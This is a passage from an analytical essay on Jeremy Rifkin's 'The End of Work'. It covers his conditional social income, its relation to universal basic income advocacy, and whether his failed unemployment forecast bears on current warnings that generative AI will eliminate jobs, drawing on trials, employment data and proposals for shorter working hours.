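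Rifkin's reasoning contributed to the confusion. In *The Alternative to Welfare*, he asked whether every member of society had a right to share in the productivity gains from computers. If so, he wrote, people who lost their jobs permanently would need "some kind of social income". He tied that income to service to strengthen neighbourhoods and the social economy, and did not argue that people have to earn their share. His appeal to justice therefore supports paying both Ana and Ben, and only his separate argument about communities excludes Ben.

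Rifkin nevertheless kept the condition. In 1996 he told Harris that government should give an "income voucher" to young people who had landed a job with a non-profit. He said he had suggested to Finland's president that 5 percent of income-tax revenue could pay for such vouchers. In ASCD's *Preparing Students for "The End of Work"* (1997), he wanted schools to prepare children for jobs in the third sector. The paperback edition, Rifkin (2004), kept the chapters on the working week and the "new social contract".

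In an undated interview, Deutsche Telekom asked Rifkin directly about unconditional basic income. He replied that the recommendation of a guaranteed income "came from my book", which overstates his role, since Friedman had published his own proposal in 1962. But he added: "I never suggested we pay people just a guaranteed income to do nothing." The only contrary evidence is a quotation from Vikoulov, a writer on futurism, who credits Rifkin with calling basic income "a practical business plan for the next step of the human journey" but does not say where Rifkin said it. Rifkin did change his timetable for shorter hours. In the interview he expected a 30-hour week, and even a 25-hour one, by 2040.

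### Rifkin's place in the basic income movement

Van Parijs and the British economist Guy Standing helped found the Basic Income Earth Network, the movement's main international body, in 1986. This was nine years before *The End of Work* was published, so they cannot have got the idea from it, and their arguments do not depend on its forecast. A *Nature* review of Van Parijs and Vanderborght's 2017 book, quoted by Schweitzer Online, noted that they defend basic income as an "instrument of freedom". According to Publishers Weekly's *Basic Income*, their supporting reasons include automation, slow growth and ecological limits. Standing's essay in Van Parijs's *Basic Income and the Left* is about inequality under global capitalism.

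Automation is more prominent in the American campaigns. Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, proposed a basic income of $1,000 a month in his 2016 book *Raising the Floor*. Columbia Business School's account of the book supports his case with Frey and Osborne's estimate, which it describes as 47 percent of jobs "in jeopardy of being eliminated". This again treats an estimate of exposure as a forecast of displacement. In *Here's Why Everyone Should Get a Basic Income*, Stern and Kravitz (2016) reject any duty to work or "perform a socially mandated task", which rules out Rifkin's condition. In an extract for the World Bank, Stern gives poverty as his first reason for a basic income and technology as his second.

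Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, also proposed $1,000 a month. His plans to fund the payment with a value added tax and to give digital credits to people who volunteer resemble Rifkin's ideas. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams combined UBI with a shorter working week, but they wanted to weaken the work ethic that Rifkin's scheme depends on. Martin Ford, whose forecast was close to Rifkin's, proposed a guaranteed income that would pay more to people who completed more education. Such similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because value added taxes were common in Europe long before 1995 and local schemes already credited volunteers for their hours.

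An opinion piece from the Basic Income Earth Network cites Rifkin for his later idea of a "collaborative commons", in which people share cheap green energy over the internet. The piece objects that a family struggling to pay for food cannot buy a solar panel, and that Rifkin's future will not arrive until poverty ends. It presents basic income as something his vision needs, not something he proposed.

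### The argument from automation to UBI

Santens, an American UBI campaigner, argues that automation is already causing unemployment, that society must therefore separate income from work, and that an unconditional basic income is the way to do it. Each of these claims is open to a different objection.

As evidence that jobs are vanishing, he cites the fall in the employed share of the population since 2000, but this is a poor test because the population includes retired people. Ewan McGaughey, a law scholar, went further in *Will Robots Automate Your Job Away?* (2018), arguing that technology can make particular jobs redundant, but that law and policy determine whether people stay unemployed. By his estimate, 42 percent of British jobs became redundant after the Second World War, yet the government maintained full employment. He also disputed Rifkin's account of how machines drove black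 farm workers off the land in the American South, noting that Martin Luther King Jr. had blamed a lack of labour rights. The British example shows that a government can manage an enormous displacement of workers, but not what would happen if machines could also do the new jobs more cheaply, as Rifkin feared.

Rifkin thought people could still earn an income by working even if market jobs vanished. Supporters of a job guarantee agree, arguing that governments can pay people to do useful work if companies won't hire them. But finding and supervising suitable work for everyone is difficult, and people who cannot work still need another source of income. Van Parijs has a different answer for people who fear losing the right to a job. The Basic Income Earth Network's summary of his case, *Philippe van Parijs, "Basic Income And Social Democracy"*, describes a basic income as a flexible form of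 job-sharing, because it lets overworked people cut their hours and so frees work for others. Rifkin's 30-hour week has the same purpose but relies on a legal limit, while a basic income works this way only if enough people choose to cut their hours.

The last step, that unconditional cash is the best payment, faces objections about cost and incentives. Paying every adult a quarter of GDP per head costs about a fifth of GDP before taxes recover any of it from the better-off, whereas Rifkin's value added tax would have raised about 2 percent. Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, reports that economists doubted whether a negative income tax improved the incentive to work, and that some thought work requirements might be better. Work requirements also have drawbacks, since officials must decide what counts as work and punish people who do too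 little.

Many advocates avoid the first step. Widerquist and Lewis (1997) noted that experts disagree about the causes of poverty, and concluded that a guaranteed income was the most efficient and comprehensive remedy whichever theory was right. Low unemployment weakens Santens's argument but doesn't affect theirs or the argument from freedom.

### Would people do the community work anyway?

Generative AI has given the automation argument a new audience. In *Backing for Universal Basic Income Is Growing*, Polychroniou attributes UBI's rising popularity to the threat from AI and interviews the economist Nancy Folbre, who thinks capital's power over labour makes a fully progressive version very hard to win. These calls for UBI include the public payment in Rifkin's programme but not the duty to serve. That omission would matter less if people with more free time took up community work voluntarily,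 as Rifkin hoped.

A large American trial offers a partial test. The non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were assigned at random, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, reports that people who received the larger sum worked between one and two hours a week less than the control group. They spent the largest share of the extra time on leisure and did not appear to replace the lost work with other productive activities.

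This is only modest evidence against the hope that free time turns into community service by itself. An hour or two a week is not much time to give to a charity, and the recipients knew that the money would stop after three years. Most of them were choosing to work a little less, whereas Rifkin was thinking of people who had lost their jobs for good and would be looking for something to do. The trial also did not offer anyone a place in a community organisation. Rifkin never expected cash alone to fill those places, so he wanted to give non-profits grants to recruit and train people.

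## Does the failed forecast count against warnings about generative AI?

At least two recent essays use *The End of Work* as a reason to doubt that generative AI will cause mass unemployment. Partridge (2026), who chairs the New Zealand Initiative, a free-market think tank, makes the fuller case in *Market for Doom*. He calls Rifkin a "doom merchant" and groups him with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and with the Club of Rome, which expected copper, lead, zinc and tin to run out before 2000. Partridge thinks they all saw what was about to disappear and wrongly assumed that nothing would replace it.

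The other essay is *AI Won't Kill Work, It Will Reinvent It*, from the free-market economics site Econlib, whose readers were discussing it in September 2025. It compares that year's AI headlines with Rifkin's warning. It accepts that machines took over many of the jobs he listed, but points out that new jobs appeared, including most of the 4.8 million that Americans now hold in computer occupations.

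Many people who cite failed forecasts to dispute warnings about AI don't mention Rifkin. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants faster adoption of new technology, did name him in *Are Robots Taking Jobs* (2013), which gave his book as its first example of work by "anti-technology zealots". Ten years later, its president, Robert Atkinson, gave the US Senate a history of panics about jobs in which he quoted Calvin Coolidge's labor secretary, President Kennedy and an AI scientist of the 1980s, but not Rifkin (Atkinson, 2023). R Street Institute's *AI and the Jobs Apocalypse That Wasn't* also leaves him out of its list of failed forecasts. On the left, Benanav (2025), in *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, argues that past predictions of mass technological unemployment failed and that current ones repeat their assumptions. He expects AI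 to make jobs less skilled and more closely watched, not to eliminate them.

Rifkin now focuses on other issues. In *Rescuing the Future* (2026), he contrasts the AI of a few technology giants with a "People's AI" that local communities would use to restore their ecosystems. His foundation's description of the book does not mention jobs.

### The argument and its premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it has roughly this structure:

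1. Rifkin forecast that computers would cause mass unemployment.
2. Mass unemployment did not come.
3. Today's warnings about AI rest on the same reasoning.
4. So today's warnings deserve little belief.

The warnings about generative AI are quite specific. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to as much as 20 percent (Atkinson 2025, *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. According to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, some AI leaders have since begun to back away from such predictions.

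American unemployment is 4.0 percent, so Rifkin's forecast has not come true. In 1995 he said that the computers firms were already buying would end mass employment, and he soon said that secretaries and bank tellers had about five years left. He has since moved the nearly workerless economy to the 2040s, in effect saying that he was early, but his original forecast was wrong whatever happens then.

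The reasoning is at least partly the same. According to Elon University's summary of his 1995 forecast, Rifkin argued that computers would break the old pattern of machines creating more jobs than they destroyed. People who now say this about AI are repeating a claim that has failed before.

Warnings about generative AI have a stronger basis than Rifkin's forecast had. Rifkin expected jobs to vanish mostly in factories, offices and shops. Generative AI also affects professional and managerial work, which grew far more after 1995 than he had expected. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes a shift in automation from routine physical tasks to the cognitive and analytical tasks of highly educated workers.

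Even sceptics concede that generative AI may threaten different jobs from earlier automation. In *Don't Panic*, written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) argues that the economy will adapt as it did to the car, but he accepts that the jobs now at risk are ones people had assumed were immune. Atkinson told the Senate that low-paid jobs had the highest risk of automation, but added that his analysis predated large language models, which might have a greater effect on knowledge work. Econlib's examples of new jobs, such as programmers and computer analysts, show that new work appeared after 1995, but they are poor evidence that people will be safe from generative AI, which can write programs itself.

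Partridge's answer is that as AI makes analysis and drafting cheap, he expects people to spend more on work that needs a body or a personal presence, such as care, carpentry, cooking and live music. He thinks a good barista may then earn more than a junior lawyer. He may be right about where the jobs will be, but his prediction about pay also depends on how many workers move into them. If many lawyers become carpenters, carpenters' pay will rise only if demand for carpentry grows faster than the number of carpenters, and former lawyers with lower incomes will not buy much carpentry.

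*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two possible futures that fit this disagreement. In one, new kinds of expertise emerge that nobody can yet imagine, and the difficulty is moving people from old work to new. In the other, machines make human expertise economically worthless, and democracies have to remain stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. The failure of Rifkin's forecast shows that the United States has been in the first situation since 1995, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could bring about the second.

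### What a run of false alarms can prove

If every wave of automation carried a 10 percent risk of mass unemployment, the chance of getting through five waves safely would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so a long run of false alarms would be unsurprising. If the risk were 50 percent each time, the chance would be only 3 percent. The historical record therefore counts heavily against the view that each new technology will probably end mass employment, but hardly at all against the view that AI carries a 10 percent risk of doing so.

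This calculation also treats the waves as alike. If the danger begins only when machines can do most of what people are paid to do, the earlier waves carried no risk, and surviving them is no evidence about the next one. The errors of Ehrlich and the Club of Rome are even less relevant because they were about food and metals, though they are a reason to distrust confident forecasters in general.

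The record is much better evidence against forecasts with dates. R Street recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would take over the field within five years. Radiologists are still in demand and earn more than $500,000 on average. Also in 2016, Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI, bet that robots would take half of all American warehouse jobs within a decade, which would have left about 450,000 jobs. The industry now employs 1.8 million people.

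Estimates of exposure have not predicted job losses well either. Atkinson compared Frey and Osborne's 2013 risk scores with what later happened to each occupation and found a correlation of 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, one of the occupations with the highest scores, grew by 16.4 percent between 2013 and 2021.

The economist Anton Korinek accepts the two standard objections, that employment figures show nothing definitive yet and that new technologies have so far created more jobs than they destroyed. But in an interview for *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do* (2026), he says economists should look ahead and plan for mass job loss in case it comes. Korinek, an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, says that people in the AI laboratories seem "just as terrified as I am" and do not appear to be exaggerating. Their sincerity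 does not make them good at predicting the labour market, as Hinton's example shows. Still, a disaster need only be reasonably possible to justify planning for it, and past false alarms do not rule that out.

### The horse

Partridge admits one exception to his rule, the working horse. Wassily Leontief, who later praised Rifkin's book, compared workers with horses in 1983, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* examined the comparison in 2015. Railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, yet the number of American horses and mules increased sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then engines spread to cars and tractors, and by 1960 only three million horses and mules were left.

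Unlimited human wants guarantee jobs only if satisfying them takes human labour. Brynjolfsson and McAfee use the example of horses to challenge the common reassurance that human wants have no limit, which Partridge calls the first law of economics. In 1900 an observer could have cited 60 years of growth to dismiss worries about demand for horses' labour as a "lump of equine labor fallacy". Demand for transport kept growing throughout the twentieth century, but engines met it instead of horses.

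Brynjolfsson and McAfee nevertheless thought people differ from horses in several ways. People want other people to provide some services, such as teaching, coaching, hospitality and sport. They also had skills that machines lacked, including dexterity, common sense and a talent for coming up with new ideas. And unlike horses, people can own capital, vote and revolt.

They expected the claim about skills to hold for at least a decade. It did, but part of it is now out of date. Virk (2026) calls AI mass unemployment a myth in *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs*, but also writes that OpenAI's system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics this year and that AI is already better company than many people. The wish for human contact should last longer where people care that a human is doing the work, as in a football match, than where a customer mainly wants patience and good advice.

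Capital, votes and revolt protect people's incomes but not their jobs, so Rifkin's forecast could come true even in a country where everyone lived comfortably on dividends from robots. Such dividends would not arrive automatically. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of every known society has owned almost nothing. Their model for sharing the wealth, Alaska's oil fund, paid each resident $1,884 in 2014.

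Partridge's own explanation is that horses could not retrain. This is true, but retraining helps only if some job exists in which a person's work is worth a living wage. A reader of the Econlib essay defended it with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In another reader's example, a person can make 6 shirts or 3 hammers a day, while a machine can make 24 shirts or 5 hammers. In the time it takes to make one hammer, the machine could make 4.8 shirts and the person only 2, so it makes sense for the person to make the hammers.

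But if anyone can run another machine for $10 a day, competition will push the price of a hammer down to $2, and the person will earn $6 a day. Under the theory, people will still have something to sell, but they may not earn enough to live on unless machines also make food and housing very cheap. In the same way, a horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but its work was rarely worth the cost of keeping it.

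### What the employment data show

The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers. According to Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), Stanford economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent in just over a year. They used payroll records, which track actual jobs and not just exposure. The decline looks like displacement but not yet technological unemployment, because some of these workers may have found jobs in other fields. The result also depends on which fields count as exposed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that measures of exposure disagree and that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use of AI.

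Studies of whole firms find that AI has had very little effect on employment. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, collects several of them. In a Census Bureau study, only about 5 percent of firms that used AI reported any effect on the size of their workforce, with 2.3 percent reporting an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. These figures count firms, not jobs, so a firm that adds five people offsets one that dismisses a thousand. When firms are weighted by employment, the shares are 3.7 percent reporting an increase and 2.4 percent a decrease, which is still no sign of a collapse. However, a16z acknowledges that researchers at Stanford, the Dallas Fed and the Census Bureau have found fewer entry-level openings in work highly exposed to AI, though some also found more openings where AI assists the worker.

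Early employment data may not show generative AI's lasting effect on jobs, since small effects could grow and early losses could prove temporary. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, explain why job losses tend to show up in payroll statistics before new jobs do. A software company that already has customers can use AI to answer their questions and cut staff hours almost at once. An entrepreneur who uses AI to build a new product must still test it, win approvals and find buyers before hiring anyone.

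They found some support for this in the computer era, when Rifkin was writing. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. That contrast is partly built in, because a firm cannot lose jobs in the year it first hires. Comparing industries is more informative. By 1982, existing firms had clearly lost ground in the industries most exposed to automation. New firms in those industries seem to have made up much of the loss by 1998, but the estimated gain is 5.9 percentage points with a standard error of 7.2, so the true gain could easily be zero.

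Esposito and Zhang also modeled what AI might do. In their model, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, but if the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and then recover. At current US employment, the sudden drop would be equivalent to losing about 7.5 million jobs and the gradual one about 400,000. Much of the dispute about AI is therefore about speed, and Rifkin's failed forecast provides little evidence about how fast firms will adopt a different technology.

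They found that, up to the first quarter of 2026, industries more exposed to language models were neither losing nor creating jobs at an unusual rate. Their model predicts this if adoption is gradual, but they acknowledge that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on employment. Other studies find that 10 to 20 percent more businesses are forming in industries where AI helps founders most. Those figures come from applications and registrations, and many of these businesses may never employ anyone. The Stanford finding doesn't contradict the industry figures, since employers can stop hiring juniors while keeping everyone else.

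Partridge reports that technology layoffs were 40 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that the firms attributed the increase to AI, yet the national unemployment rate had not moved. A count of layoffs does not measure net job loss, because it leaves out workers who were soon rehired and any new jobs, such as the skilled trades work that a16z attributes to building data centres. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

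Layoff counts also miss reductions in hiring. If 15 of a firm's 100 employees leave in a year and it replaces only 10, it has cut five jobs without laying anyone off. This would most affect young people looking for a first job, so even a low layoff count would not refute the Stanford result.

Atkinson thinks Amodei's warning sounds worse than it is. In ITIF's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), he says that even if half of all entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared over five years, the loss would equal about six weeks of normal turnover in the labour market. The comparison is useful for scale, but in normal turnover most people who leave a job move to another that already exists, whereas Amodei was warning that the jobs themselves would go.

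### Fewer jobs or shorter hours?

Martin Ford, whose 2015 book made a forecast close to Rifkin's, restated his case in August 2026 in In These Times' *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*. He still expects disruption in virtually every industry and profession, but he now also argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to replace workers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025, and the AI industry must eventually earn a return on such sums. American workers together earn about $18 trillion a year, so replacing them is the largest market available. One start-up, Mechanize, openly aims to automate all work.

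This shows that companies have a powerful motive to replace workers, as Rifkin's account of corporate cost-cutting also stressed, but not that they can. AI companies could also earn their return by selling tools that make employees more productive. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) identifies the main points in dispute. Those it calls "alarmed" expect rapid progress and easy adoption, with AI taking over some jobs entirely. A "patient" group expects errors, brittle systems and the difficulty of reorganising firms to slow these changes. An "excited" group expects higher productivity to create large numbers of new jobs centred on people.

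Dean Baker, an economist on the left, thinks AI need not cause unemployment even if the alarmed view is right. His reason, in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang* (Baker, 2026), is that the number of hours people work can change. In May he had explained in *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, published in Common Dreams, that if AI could take all the jobs, the people still working would be enormously productive, and that rich countries have dealt with rising productivity for 200 years. "We have long known how to deal with it; we shorten work hours," he wrote.

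The economist Alex Tabarrok makes the same point with numbers in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), equating 40 percent unemployment with a three-day week. If 100 people work five days each, they supply 500 days of labour. If AI reduces the need to 300, either 60 people keep working five days and 40 have no job, or all 100 work three days. The amount of work is the same, but in the first case 40 people have lost their wages. The article objects that employers are not sharing out the time, since executives whose staff can now do eight hours' work in two are not sending them home.

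Shorter hours may therefore need a law or strong unions. Schor (2025), a sociologist at Boston College, urged the Senate to consider a 32-hour week as part of its response to AI. Even a law would work only while an hour of human labour was still worth a decent wage. If a machine could do the same work for $2 an hour, employers would have no more reason to hire people for three days a week than for five. Baker's remedy suits an economy in which employers need fewer hours of work but people's work is still valuable. Rifkin paired his proposal for a 30-hour week with a social wage for people no employer would hire, however short the week.
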